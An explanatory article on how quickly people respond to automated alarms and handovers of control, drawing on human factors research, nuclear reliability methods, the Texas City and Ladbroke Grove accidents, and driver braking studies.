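# How long people take to respond when automation raises an alarm or hands back control

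## How a person responds to an automated alert, and how the time is measured

Response time to an automated alert is the interval between a machine's signal that something needs attention and a person's first relevant action. It is studied in human factors, the field concerned with how people and equipment work together. It matters wherever machinery or software does the routine work while a person stands by, including in refineries, power stations, cockpits, cars, hospital wards and network security teams. The person is usually there to step in when the machine fails or encounters a situation its designers did not foresee. How much protection this gives depends on how long people take to respond well and how much time the process allows.

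### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which a machine runs a process and a person monitors it, sets its goals and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to an analogy with a manager, who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. In their strict sense, the computer senses the process, acts on it and corrects itself, with only "blanket authorization" from the supervisor. In a broader sense, the computer may only condense data for display or turn a person's commands into detailed actions. The person at the screen cannot always tell which is happening, because everything passes through the computer in both cases.

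Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists diagnosis separately, which is useful here because diagnosis often takes up much of the response time. No supervisor can watch every event in a complex system, so the system has to use alerts, or alarms, to point out the ones that matter.

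The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes the workload of a refinery operator on March 23, 2005, the day an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. The operator was running three process units alone from a central control room. BP's own assessment was that those units took about 10.5 hours of work in a 12-hour shift under normal conditions. That day the operator was also restarting part of one unit, including a 170-foot tower that separates hydrocarbons.

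The tower had two high-level alarms. The first sounded at 3:09 a.m., and the night shift acknowledged it. Operators expected that alarm because they habitually filled the tower past the alarm's set point during startups. The second, a backup set slightly higher, never sounded. By 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the operator's screen showed a faulty level reading of about 8 feet and falling. Flow into and out of the unit appeared on separate screens, and nobody in the crew knew that the tower was overfilling.

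### The stages of a response

A chain of events leads from a fault to its remedy. The machine detects the fault and presents an alert. A person notices the alert, works out what it means, chooses an action and carries it out. Then the action takes effect on the process. At Texas City, the backup alarm failed at the start of the chain. A person noticed the alarm that did work, but none of the later steps followed.

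Stanton's 1994 book chapter, *Alarm initiated activities*, describes the human part of the response in more detail. *Alarm information in fault diagnosis* (Stanton, 1991) reports six stages that he identified from interviews, questionnaires and observations: observe, accept, analyze, investigate, correct and monitor. The 1994 chapter adds a final stage, reset, and offers all seven as a framework for research.

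- *Observe*: the operator detects that something is abnormal.
- *Accept*: the operator acknowledges the alarm, usually with a key press that silences it and stops it flashing.
- *Analyze*: a fairly quick judgment whether to ignore the alarm, keep watching, try a superficial fix or look for the cause.
- *Investigate*: the search for the underlying cause.
- *Correct*: the action on the process.
- *Monitor*: checking whether the action worked.
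- *Reset*: clearing the alarm once the condition behind it has gone.

In Stanton's example, an operator is filling a tank through a pipe with a valve and a pump when an alarm signals that the pump has overheated. The operator silences the alarm and then has at least four explanations to consider: a fault in the pump, an empty storage vessel, a blocked or leaking pipe, or a closed valve. Stopping the pump could count as a success because it would protect the pump and clear the alarm, even without identifying the cause. Finding the closed valve and opening it could also count as a success, because the filling could then continue.

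Operators told Stanton that they often try a quick correction first "just to see what happens", and investigate only if the alarm does not clear. In the model, critical incidents need this investigation and routine ones do not. Trying a correction first also means that people go back and forth between stages, and each return adds time.

A person may notice a fault some time before visibly responding to it. Stanton cites an eye-movement study by Moray and Rotenberg (1989) in which people running a simulated process looked at a fault many times before acting on it, probably because they wanted to finish dealing with another fault first. Other delays arise when people have to coordinate. NUREG-2256, a method for estimating operator error published by the US nuclear regulator (NRC) in 2022, divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making and action, and adds coordination between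 teams as a fifth function that can fail.

### The time-budget condition

A response is in time only if all the stages together fit into the time the process allows. The condition can be written with one letter for each stage:

*n* + *u* + *c* + *x* + *e* < *B*, where *B* = *W* − *d* − *p*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *W* | the whole window, from the start of the fault to the moment after which a response no longer helps |
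| *d* | time until the machine detects the fault |
| *p* | time from detection until the alert is there to see or hear |
| *B* | the time budget: what remains of the window when the alert appears |
| *n* | time until the person notices the alert |
| *u* | time to work out what it means |
| *c* | time to choose an action |
| *x* | time to carry it out, including any walk to a valve or panel |
| *e* | time until the action takes effect on the process |

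A slow sensor delays the alert, which leaves the person less time to respond. A slow process also reduces that time, because the person's action takes longer to have an effect. Stanton points out that in many plants a long time passes between an action and any change on the display, so operators have to act well before they can see whether they were right.

Nuclear safety analysts apply a version of this condition as a first test. Under NUREG-1921, the NRC's guidelines for analyzing operators' actions during fires, they add the time for diagnosis to the time for execution, including travel, and compare the total with the time available. If the total is larger, they set the probability of failure to 1, so the plant may claim no credit for the operator. They do the same if the fire has disabled every cue, blocked access to the place where the work must be done, or left too few people to do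 it.

Response time usually means the time up to the first relevant action. This is only part of the left-hand side, since it leaves out most of *x* and all of *e*. Response times shorter than the budget therefore do not by themselves show that the condition holds.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Depending on the study, a reported response or reaction time may end at the first glance at a display, the first deliberate input, the correct diagnosis, or the moment when the problem is over. In research on automated cars, takeover time ends at the first deliberate steering, braking or button input, though the driver's hands may be back on the wheel well before then. Two studies may therefore report different times only because they stopped timing at different events.

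The last minutes at Texas City show how much measured response times can differ. The tower's first relief valve opened at 1:13:56 p.m., and the crew saw the pressure jump. The CSB took the times of later events from the control system's data.

| Event | Time after the first relief valve opened |
|---|---|
| Operator reduces fuel to the furnace heating the feed | 1 min 34 s |
| Operator fully opens the valve that drains the tower to storage | 2 min 4 s |
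| Crew starts a pump that returns product to the tower | 3 min 18 s |
| Lead operator shuts off the furnace fuel | 6 min 3 s |
| Vapor cloud explodes | 6 min 8 s |
| Crew stops the feed into the tower | did not happen |

The response time was a minute and a half or six minutes, or there was no response, depending on which action counts. It depends as much on the starting point. The operators said they began to shut off the fuel about 15 seconds after a radio call reported liquid overflowing from the vent stack. That was six minutes after the relief valve opened and more than ten hours after the 3:09 a.m. alarm. A study of how fast operators acknowledge alarms would have recorded that alarm as answered during the night.

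### Speed and correctness

The crew at Texas City took their first action quickly, but they based it on a wrong diagnosis. They attributed the pressure to trapped gas or to too little product flowing back into the tower. An alarm on the drum that catches released liquid had not sounded, which the operator took as support for that view. The CSB calculated that liquid reached the top of the vent stack 4 minutes and 22 seconds after the first relief valve opened. The crew took three actions in that time, none of which stopped the feed.

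A prompt response can also make things worse, and a measure of response time alone would still rate it as good. NUREG-1921 has a category for well-intentioned actions that aggravate an accident. In one example, a fire damages instrument cables and produces a false reading of high pressure in the reactor's cooling system. The crew follows its procedure and stops the low-pressure injection pumps, and the core loses cooling. The NRC considers this case unlikely because the crew has a second gauge to compare.

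For this reason the method in NUREG-2256 keeps the two kinds of failure apart. *Pc* is the probability that people fail in perceiving, thinking, acting or coordinating even though they have enough time. *Pt* is the probability that the time they need exceeds the time they have. The overall probability of failure is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *Pc*)(1 − *Pt*)

If a crew has a 5 percent chance of getting the task wrong and a 10 percent chance of running out of time, the overall probability of failure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5 percent. Allowing more time can remove the risk of running out of time and still leave the risk of error. Pressing people to hurry may make them less likely to run out of time but more likely to make mistakes, since the NRC counts time pressure among the factors that increase errors. Readers can therefore learn little about safety from a response time without the share of correct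 responses, or from a success rate without a time limit.

### Why the average misleads

Most response times cluster at the short end of the range and a few are much longer, a pattern statisticians call right-skewed. Everyone needs some minimum time to respond, but there is no upper limit on how long a response can take. An operator may be busy with another fault, open the wrong screen, or settle on a wrong explanation and have to start again. These slow responses raise the mean above the median, the time within which half of the responses occur.

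In a made-up but realistic case, the median response to an alarm is 60 seconds and the times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve (here with a standard deviation of 0.6). The mean is then 72 seconds. If the designer allows 72 seconds, 38 responses in 100 will be too late. For 95 in 100 to be on time, the designer must allow 161 seconds, the 95th percentile. The 99th percentile is 242 seconds, more than three times the mean. Even with 242 seconds allowed, a plant with a thousand such alarms a year should expect about ten late responses.

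High percentiles are harder to measure than averages. In an experiment with 20 people, the 95th percentile depends on the slowest one or two, and the 99th is largely guesswork. People who never respond have no response time to average, so researchers may drop them, and the average then describes only those who responded. Researchers can include them in a percentile by counting them as slower than everyone who responded.

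A designer cannot find a percentile of the total response time by adding up that percentile for each stage. If the stages vary independently, the sum of their 95th percentiles will normally overstate the 95th percentile of the total, because one person is seldom slow at every stage. The sum of the medians understates the median of the total. The designer has to combine the full distributions, which is one reason for studies such as Yang, Boring and Park's *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, which covers the times of small, single steps in an operator's task.

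The time available is uncertain too. Suh et al. (2021) object to using a single best estimate of it in severe nuclear accidents, because nobody can predict exactly how the damage will unfold. NUREG-2256 therefore treats both the time needed and the time available as distributions, and calculates *Pt* from their overlap, where the crew needs more time than it has. Filling in those distributions still takes judgment. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) bases its guidance partly on published data and partly on expert estimates.

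### Approval, veto and later review

The consequences of a slow response depend on what the machine does before the person responds. According to a Taylor & Francis textbook, Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation in 1978, from fully manual to fully automatic. People often group three arrangements between these extremes together as human oversight.

Under *approval*, the machine proposes an action and waits for the person's answer. All of the person's response time (*n*, *u*, *c* and the time to answer) comes before the action and counts against the time budget. If nobody answers, the machine does not act and the fault continues.

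Under a *veto*, the machine announces an action and carries it out unless a person stops it within a set period. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case of supervisory control, which works much like a veto, an elevator operator sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reverses the closing doors. If the operator looks up too late, the doors close on the passenger without delay.

Under *later review*, the machine acts first and the person checks afterwards. The person's response time is then no longer part of the condition for that action, but it determines how long a mistaken action stands before somebody corrects it, and some actions cannot be reversed. Emergency systems in nuclear plants already work this way. In extreme conditions, they insert control rods and inject coolant without waiting for the operators, who then handle the follow-up. Operators still manage less threatening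 failures from the start.

Approval is only as strict as the thinking that precedes it, although it looks like the strictest of the three. Stanton found that when many alarms arrive in quick succession, operators repeatedly press the "accept" key without reading the messages. If people treat an approval button the same way, the log will contain a human decision for every action, but each will have taken very little time, with *u* and *c* close to zero.

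## The fastest a person can respond

Pressing "accept" without reading the message is close to what psychologists call a simple reaction, in which there is only one possible signal and one possible response. A simple reaction takes about a fifth of a second, and a considered response to an alert cannot be faster. Choosing between actions adds tenths of a second, and searching a set of screens adds seconds.

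### One signal, one response

Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 people aged 18 to 65 in New Zealand. A bull's-eye flashed on a screen every 1 to 1.8 seconds, and participants clicked a mouse button as fast as they could. They took 231 milliseconds (ms) on average, or 213 ms after correction for delays in the screen and the mouse.

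Woods and colleagues also used a separate test of fast finger tapping to estimate how much of this time the movement took. Subtracting that estimate left 131 ms for detecting the signal. Older people took no longer to detect the signal, but total reaction time rose by 0.55 ms per year of age, so age seems to slow the movement. The increase over a 45-year working life is about 25 ms, which hardly matters when a task takes several seconds.

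Equipment can affect response times more than age does. Earlier large studies reported averages from 233 ms to almost 400 ms, and according to Woods and colleagues, hardware alone can add up to 100 ms. *Methodological Problems With Online Concussion Testing* reports that a touchscreen setup added about 399 ms when a mechanism with a known delay responded in place of a person. Such a delay is a measurement error in an experiment, but in a control room a slow screen or input device uses up part of the time available to respond.

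People react faster to sound than to light. The healthy comparison group in *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances* averaged 211 ms for a sound and 250 ms for a visual signal. This is partly because sound signals reach the brain in 8 to 10 ms and light signals in 20 to 40 ms, according to *Detection-Response Task*, a review of a method for measuring mental workload. Touch usually falls in between. *Optimizing electrotactile stimulation intensity for responses under cognitive load* reports a median of 329 ms for an electrical pulse on the skin and 360 ms for a visual signal. The visual results of these two experiments differ by 110 ms, far more than the difference between senses within either one, so comparisons between senses are safest within a single experiment.

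All these participants knew that a signal was coming within moments. People who do not expect one take longer.

### Choosing between responses

Choice reaction time is the time a person takes when there are several possible signals, each with its own response. In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick sat with each finger on a key while one of up to ten lamps lit up every five seconds, and pressed the matching key. His reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. A year later Ray Hyman showed that the probability of each signal matters as well as the number. The result is the Hick-Hyman law:

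*T* = *a* + *bH*

*T* is the average reaction time, *a* is the time for everything except the choice, *b* is the extra time per bit of uncertainty, and *H* is the uncertainty in bits. For *n* equally likely options, *H* is log₂ *n*, so doubling the number of options adds one bit. For options that aren't equally likely, *H* is the sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*) over all the options, where *p* is each option's probability.

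Eight equally likely options give 3 bits of uncertainty. If *a* is 0.2 seconds and *b* is 0.15 seconds per bit, the response takes 0.2 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.65 seconds. If one option instead comes up half the time and the other seven share the rest equally, the uncertainty falls to 2.4 bits and the average time to 0.56 seconds.

The slope *b* varies greatly from task to task. *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) reviews the evidence and puts the slope at about 200 ms per bit for Hick's lamps and keys. It approaches zero when signal and response match naturally, which psychologists call stimulus-response compatibility. In a pilot test reported in *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*, six young people reached either for a button that lit up or for the one opposite it. Reaching for the opposite button more than doubled the slope.

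| Task | Slope (ms per bit) | Extra time for eight options |
|---|---|---|
| Press the key assigned to a lamp | about 200 | about 600 ms |
| Reach for the button opposite the lit one | 68 | 204 ms |
| Reach for the lit button | 31 | 93 ms |
| Press the key that vibrates under the finger | near 0 | almost none |
| Read a numeral aloud | near 0 | almost none |

Practice also reduces the slope. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which two months of practice cut it from 73 to 23 ms per bit. In another, a person who had practiced a key-pressing task for six months chose among ten options as fast as between two. Both experiments involved a lot of training on one fixed task. Teichner and Krebs (1972) analyzed earlier studies of visual signals and found that the data followed somewhat different functions after at least 3,000 practice trials.

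Eye movements are an exception to the law. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005) report in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection* that the time before the eyes start to move does not depend on the number of possible targets. An operator may therefore look toward a flashing light as quickly on a crowded panel as on a sparse one, but still take longer on the crowded panel to choose what to do.

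The Hick-Hyman law holds for simple tasks with about 1 to 4 bits of uncertainty, but designers often apply it more broadly. It predicts that splitting a long list into short menus makes choosing slower, though many cite it as a reason to do this. With the values above, one choice among 16 options takes 0.8 seconds, while two successive choices among four take 0.5 seconds each, or 1 second in all, because *a* is counted twice. Grouping may still help people find the right item, but the law does not describe visual search. Liu and colleagues advise designers to study search and decision-making directly.

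### Two signals close together

When two signals arrive close together and each needs its own response, the second response is usually late. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. It appears even when one signal is a sound and the other a light, and when a person answers one by voice and the other by hand.

Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, explains the interference between two simple tasks with a bottleneck. People can perceive one signal while dealing with another, and carry out one movement while choosing the next, but they can choose only one response at a time. Pashler compares this to a bank with a single teller, where a customer can fill out a deposit slip while waiting but cannot be served until the customer in front has finished.

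Suppose a person has two tasks, and each requires 100 ms to perceive the signal, 200 ms to choose a response and 150 ms to move, or 450 ms in all. The second signal comes 50 ms after the first.

| Event | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Signal appears | 0 ms | 50 ms |
| Perception ends | 100 ms | 150 ms |
| Choice begins | 100 ms | 300 ms |
| Choice ends | 300 ms | 500 ms |
| Movement ends | 450 ms | 650 ms |
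| Response time | 450 ms | 600 ms |

The second task waits 150 ms for the first choice to finish, so its response time rises from 450 to 600 ms. The delay disappears once the signals are at least 200 ms apart.

The model predicts that if the second signal in the example were harder to see, so that perceiving it took 100 ms longer, the second response would come no later, because the person would have been waiting anyway. Experiments support this, finding that dimming the second signal delays the response less when the signals are close together in time. Making the second choice harder, however, should delay the response by the full extra time the choice takes, whatever the interval between the signals. When McCann and Johnston (1992) scrambled the pairing of shapes and keys, the second response slowed by about 60 ms whether the signals were close together or far apart.

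Pashler also reports an experiment in which the first response was either one keypress or three. The three keypresses took 489 ms longer to finish but delayed the second task by only 64 ms, so the delay comes mostly from choosing the first response rather than carrying it out. Retrieving something from memory also has to wait, which matters for an operator trying to recall a procedure.

*Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* reports that a simple keypress task can delay a second response by half a second or more. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 7 meters in half a second, so the delay can matter outside the laboratory.

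### Whether practice removes the bottleneck

Psychologists disagree about whether the bottleneck is a fixed limit of the brain. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001) asked a small group of students to name a tone as "one", "two" or "three" and, at the same time, press a key that matched the position of a circle. They told the students to treat the tasks as equally important and paid them for speed. At first, doing both together slowed the tone task by 121 ms and the key task by 46 ms. After about 2,000 trials of each task, these delays had fallen to 11 and 4 ms, too small to distinguish from zero.

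When the same students then had to answer the tone first, the delay returned. Schumacher and colleagues concluded that people can make two choices at once and that the delay reflects how they schedule the tasks. A third experiment used a less natural pairing of positions and keys. After six sessions, some students did both tasks with almost no slowing, while others still slowed considerably. The average slowdowns on the two tasks were 96 and 56 ms.

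*Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) argued in reply that flaws in such experiments had hidden the interference. It reduced those flaws and found statistically significant interference. However, the four experiments in *What causes residual dual-task interference after practice?* (2006) found interference that remained after practice without any sign of a bottleneck. Some researchers instead hold that people divide a limited capacity between both choices, which slows both. *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment* (August 2026) still lists this as a rival account.

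A bottleneck may remain even when doing two tasks together causes almost no delay, because it slows people only when both tasks need it at the same moment. Suppose two signals appear together, one taking 100 ms to perceive and the other 150 ms, and practice has cut each choice from 200 to 50 ms. The first choice is finished at 150 ms, just when the second is ready to start, so neither task is delayed.

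Recent experiments by Torsten Schubert, Roman Liepelt and Tilo Strobach support this reading. Participants practiced two tasks for up to 12 days and became faster and more accurate. However, the underlying processes still did not run fully in parallel, and even small changes to the tasks brought back delays and errors (Leonhardt, 2026, *Psychology*, press statement from the University of Halle).

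The dispute matters less than it seems to for people who supervise machines. Both sides agree that thousands of repetitions of the same two simple tasks can nearly remove the delay from doing them together. But an operator seldom has that much practice with a particular pair of alarms, and will probably have to make one decision after the other. The wait grows as more alarms join the queue.

### How tenths of a second become 18 seconds

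On October 5, 1999, a commuter train leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided with a high-speed train, killing 31 people. The signaler responded about 18 seconds after the first alarm, 3 seconds before the collision. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, criticized the delay but accepted that a faster response could not have prevented the crash.

In *Modelling of human alarm handling response times*, Stanton and Baber (2008) asked whether 18 seconds was a reasonable response time. They noted that hearing an alarm and pressing a button to cancel it might take 3 or 4 seconds. But every type of alarm made the same "tweet", so the signaler had to find the message on one screen and then the train on one of four others. Only about 1 in 100 alarms needed any action, and a train that ran past a red signal normally stopped a short way beyond it.

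The first estimate applied times from 13 papers on aviation, nuclear power and process control to the stages of Stanton's alarm model. The shortest times were 1 second to observe the alarm, 1 to accept it, 2 to analyze it, 6 to investigate and 7 to correct the problem, a total of 17 seconds. The longest times added up to 90 seconds. None of the times came from railways, and adding the shortest times from different experiments gives a lower limit rather than a typical response time.

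For the second estimate, Stanton and Baber broke the signaler's work into small steps and gave each a time from research on computer use. A person can listen and look at the same time but cannot look at two screens at once, so some steps overlap and others must happen in sequence. The total time is that of the longest sequence, called the critical path.

| Kind of step | Time on the critical path |
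|---|---|
| Hearing the alarm | 0.3 s |
| Searching the screens | 10.8 s |
| Reading messages and identifying trains | 1.7 s |
| Diagnosing and planning | 4.0 s |
| Moving the cursor and pressing the button | 1.8 s |

The steps add up to 18.5 seconds, which Stanton and Baber give as about 19. Searching takes more than half of that time. Acknowledging the alarm adds no time, because the signaler can press the acknowledgment key while doing something else.

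Stanton and Baber judged the signaler's response commendable. The close match between 17, 18 and 19 seconds is weaker evidence than it looks, because the modeled time depends on which steps are included. Another version of their model, in which the signaler first sends a message to stop the train, took 24 seconds. The version they used has the signaler check the alarm list and the train a second time, and without that check it would take about 15 seconds. They have a stronger case that 3 or 4 seconds would not have been enough, since all these versions take several times as long.

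### What training and design can shorten

Training does little to shorten simple reaction time. *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* found no improvement when people repeated the test. Designers can save about 40 ms by using a sound instead of a light, and sometimes several tenths of a second by using faster equipment. At Ladbroke Grove, eliminating the time the signaler's hand movements took would have saved less than 2 seconds.

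Training can do more to speed up the choice of a response, if people practice the same signals and responses many times. Real emergencies are too rare to provide that practice, so people need drills and simulators. Judging by the experiments from Halle, what they learn also carries over poorly to an emergency that differs from the drill.

A better workstation design could have shortened the response at Ladbroke Grove, mostly by reducing the 10.8 seconds spent searching. A distinct sound for a train past a red signal, and one display showing that train and any other in its path, could have removed much of that time. Without any searching, the modeled response would still take nearly 8 seconds, about half of it spent on diagnosis and planning.

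Some of the delay came from the railway. The signaler told the inquiry that they watched the screens after the first alarm and expected the train to stop, as trains had in every earlier case. The next alarm, which showed that the train was still moving, came 7 seconds after the first, and faster thinking would not have made it come sooner. The signaler could have acted without waiting for it, but a rule to do so every time would stop many trains for no reason.

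A person can respond to a signal in close to a fifth of a second only if somebody has decided beforehand what the response will be. The person then only has to detect the signal, and has no time to judge whether the alarm is right.

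## Expected and surprise events, and what laboratory times are worth

In a reaction-time experiment, participants know that a signal is coming, what it will look like and what to do about it. They can watch the right spot with a finger on the right button, so they have prepared much of their response before the signal appears. A worker who does not expect a signal may be looking elsewhere, and then has to work out what it means and whether to act. The best measurements of this difference come from studies of drivers braking.

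### Braking with and without warning

In *Driver's brake-reaction times* (1965, usually cited in its 1971 journal version), Johansson and Rumar wanted to know how fast drivers brake when they don't expect to need to. Police stopped 321 drivers on an open road in Sweden, and the researchers told them to brake as soon as they heard a horn, which would sound within the next 10 kilometers. The researchers measured the time from the start of the horn until the brake lights came on.

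These drivers were expecting the horn. To estimate the effect of surprise, Johansson and Rumar tested five other drivers both with and without warning. They fitted these drivers' everyday cars with a device that might sound after a few hours of driving or only after several days, according to *Reaktionstid*, a Danish research review (Herrstedt, 2007). Surprise made response times about 1.35 times as long, so Johansson and Rumar multiplied the large group's times by that factor. The corrected median was 0.9 seconds, and they estimated that a quarter of drivers would take longer than 1.2 seconds.

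The correction factor comes from only five people, all of whom had practiced responding to the sound. Applying it to everyone also assumes that surprise slows all drivers in the same proportion. Herrstedt reports that a similar study in 1984 found a factor of 1.75, which would raise the median from 0.9 to almost 1.2 seconds.

Olson and Sivak (1986) used an obstacle instead of a sound. They told 64 drivers only that the study was about driver behavior. After 10 to 15 minutes on a quiet rural road, each driver came over a hill at about 30 miles per hour and found a block of foam in the lane 46 meters ahead, less than 4 seconds away. The median time to brake was 1.1 seconds and the 95th percentile was about 1.6 seconds, with no difference between the 49 younger and 15 older drivers.

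Olson and Sivak measured response time from the moment the driver first saw the block. To find that moment, they took each driver over the route again and asked where the block had come into sight. Marc Green, in *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time*, objects that on the repeat drive the driver was looking for it. The method also leaves out any delay before the driver noticed the block, even though that delay reduces the time available in an emergency.

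In 2000 Green, a human factors specialist who works on accident reconstruction, reviewed the published experiments and sorted them by how much the driver expected the event. In *Driver Reaction Time*, Green later divided the estimates into the time before the foot starts to move and the time the movement takes.

| Event | Example | Before moving | Moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | A signal the driver is waiting for | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
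| Unexpected but common | Brake lights on the car ahead | just over 1 s | 0.2 s | 1.25 s |
| Surprise | A pedestrian or car crossing the road | 1.2 s | 0.3 s | 1.5 s |

Surprise roughly doubles the total, and nearly all of the extra time passes before the foot leaves the accelerator.

### Urgency and the driver's options

Summala replied to Green the same year. Both agreed that no single reaction time fits all driving, but Summala thought Green's three figures had the same problem to a lesser degree, because each averaged over situations of very different urgency and mixed simulator results with results from real roads. Summala argued that unwarned drivers on real roads brake after 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on average, not 1.5, when an obstacle is about 4 seconds away. Half respond in under a second when a traffic light turns yellow just ahead of them.

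Summala also attributed many of the slow responses to drivers having learned that it is often better to wait, because the need to brake may disappear. A long response time can therefore come from a sensible decision to wait.

Later work supports Summala on urgency. Green reports that in a car-following experiment by Wang et al. (2016), the average response time fell from 3.01 to 1.35 seconds as the gap shortened and the car ahead braked harder. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) examined recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. They measured urgency by looming, the growth of the lead vehicle's image on the driver's retina relative to the image's size. Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after looming reached a certain level, and sooner in more urgent cases.

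Urgency does not always speed people up, because their response also depends on what they can do. Green describes a driver who finds a truck blocking the whole road, with a ditch on one side and oncoming traffic on the other. Because every option looks bad, the driver may hesitate for a long time or never respond. Most experiments have measured only when drivers respond, so Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, used a simulator to study which evasive maneuver drivers choose and how they carry it out.

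Head-on conflicts show the effect of waiting most clearly. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) combined simulator data with recordings of everyday driving and found that drivers see the oncoming vehicle, wait, and then respond. How long they wait depends on the time left, their uncertainty and their escape routes. Waiting makes sense because the other driver may still return to the correct lane. The signaler at Ladbroke Grove waited for a similar reason, expecting the train to stop. If the whole interval is counted as reaction time, this wait will be mistaken for slow thinking.

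Green has since gone further than Summala. The article that gives the three estimates now opens with a warning that a standard reaction time "cannot and does not exist".

### When to start the clock

In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022), Engström, Liu and colleagues at Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, propose timing such responses instead from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expects. Brake lights ahead on an otherwise empty freeway start the clock, but brake lights on a car approaching a red light do not, because the driver expects that car to brake.

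In this account, the driver begins with a belief, such as "that car will give way", and surprising evidence gradually overturns it. The driver acts once the evidence is strong enough. The time from the first surprising evidence to the point where the conflict should be plain is called the ramp-up time. Engström and colleagues marked both moments by hand in video of 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes and fitted a line to the results:

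response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

Suppose a driver has the right of way at an intersection and another car approaches from a side road at 12 meters per second (27 miles per hour). The car comes into view 72 meters from the driver's lane and never slows down. Engström and colleagues treat it as surprising once it would need to brake harder than 3 meters per second squared to stop before the lane, which happens 24 meters away. The conflict is plain 2 seconds later, when the car enters the lane, so the predicted response time is 0.63 + 0.47 × 2 = 1.57 seconds.

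| Event | Time since the car came into view | Its distance from the lane |
|---|---|---|
| The other car comes into view | 0 s | 72 m |
| Predicted braking, with a fixed 1.5 s from first view | 1.5 s | 54 m |
| The car can no longer stop without hard braking | 4.0 s | 24 m |
| Predicted braking, with the surprise-based formula | 5.6 s | 5 m |
| The car enters the driver's lane | 6.0 s | 0 m |

Counting a fixed reaction time from first view predicts that the driver will brake while the other car is still 54 meters away and behaving normally. If the driver actually brakes at 5.6 seconds, the response time is 5.6 seconds counted from first view, negative counted from when the car enters the lane, and 1.6 seconds counted from the first surprising evidence. If the other car had instead been waiting at the line and pulled out, with a ramp-up time of half a second, the predicted response time for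 the same driver would be about 0.9 seconds. The formula used here was fitted to rear-end conflicts, so the right numbers for crossing traffic may differ.

Engström and colleagues checked the formula against the average response times in four simulator studies, which ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds. The formula accounted for 62 percent of the variation between these averages, but it predicted only 2.36 seconds for the slowest. Green's fixed 1.25 seconds was close to the average in only one of the four studies. The formula predicts individual response times less well, since ramp-up time explained about 30 percent of their variation among the 36 real events.

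The method also depends on human judgment of what the driver expected. Two people marked each video and had to discuss any disagreement of 0.3 seconds or more. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes calculating surprise from traffic data instead.

In simulated conflicts, Waymo compares its cars with a model of a sober, alert driver who is looking at the danger. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company can make this test stricter or easier by changing the model driver's response time, so the outcome depends partly on the response time Waymo chooses. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of related models in which evidence builds up to a decision, reports that replacing a fixed reaction time with such a model made simulated drivers adjust their speed intermittently, as real drivers do.

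The same reasoning may help explain why plant operators miss problems. At Texas City, neither the alarm that the night shift expected nor the faulty level reading that afternoon contradicted what the operators believed.

### How experiments bias the results

Most features of a typical experiment make people look faster than they would be at work.

| Feature of the experiment | Effect on measured times | Reason |
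|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials | Too short | The event is no longer a surprise |
| Instructions to respond fast | Too short | Nobody has to decide whether to act |
| Short sessions | Too short | Attention has had no time to fade |
| No real danger | Too short or too long | People have less reason to hurry, but also less to fear from a sudden maneuver |
| Volunteers | Usually too short | Fit and confident people are more likely to sign up |
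| Leaving out people who never responded | Too short | The worst cases are missing |

Repetition makes responses much faster. Herrstedt describes a research program with more than 2,000 braking trials, mostly on a closed track, in which younger drivers averaged 0.52 seconds and older drivers 0.66. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports an average of about 1.1 seconds and a 95th percentile of 2.0 seconds for an unexpected object. Drivers are also usually quicker at their second takeover from an automated car than at their first, and pilots handle a failure better when they have rehearsed it in the same form.

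Some experiments meant to study surprise warn participants in the instructions. Green cites two studies of unexpected pedestrians in which researchers told drivers beforehand to watch for obstacles and brake as fast as possible. Short sessions similarly test drivers while they are still alert. People often start to miss signals within half an hour of beginning a task, and Olson and Sivak's drivers met the foam block well before that.

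The effect of removing danger is harder to judge. A driver has less reason to hurry for a foam block than for a truck. In a field experiment that Herrstedt summarizes, young athletes following another car responded to its brake lights 97 percent of the time when it really slowed down, but 83 percent of the time when only the lights came on, and they responded faster to the real braking. But a driver at 30 miles per hour on an empty road can brake hard without much fear of a skid, while drivers on a freeway often brake gently at first for fear of losing control.

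A small simulator study from 2003, also in Herrstedt's review, shows how average response times can miss people who drop out or do not respond. Forty percent of the older recruits had to leave the experiment, against 14 percent of the younger ones, mainly because of simulator sickness. Of those who finished, 12 older and 12 younger drivers faced a car running a red light. The older drivers averaged 1.50 seconds and the younger ones 1.14, a modest difference. But these averages cannot include the four older drivers and one younger driver who neither braked nor accelerated.

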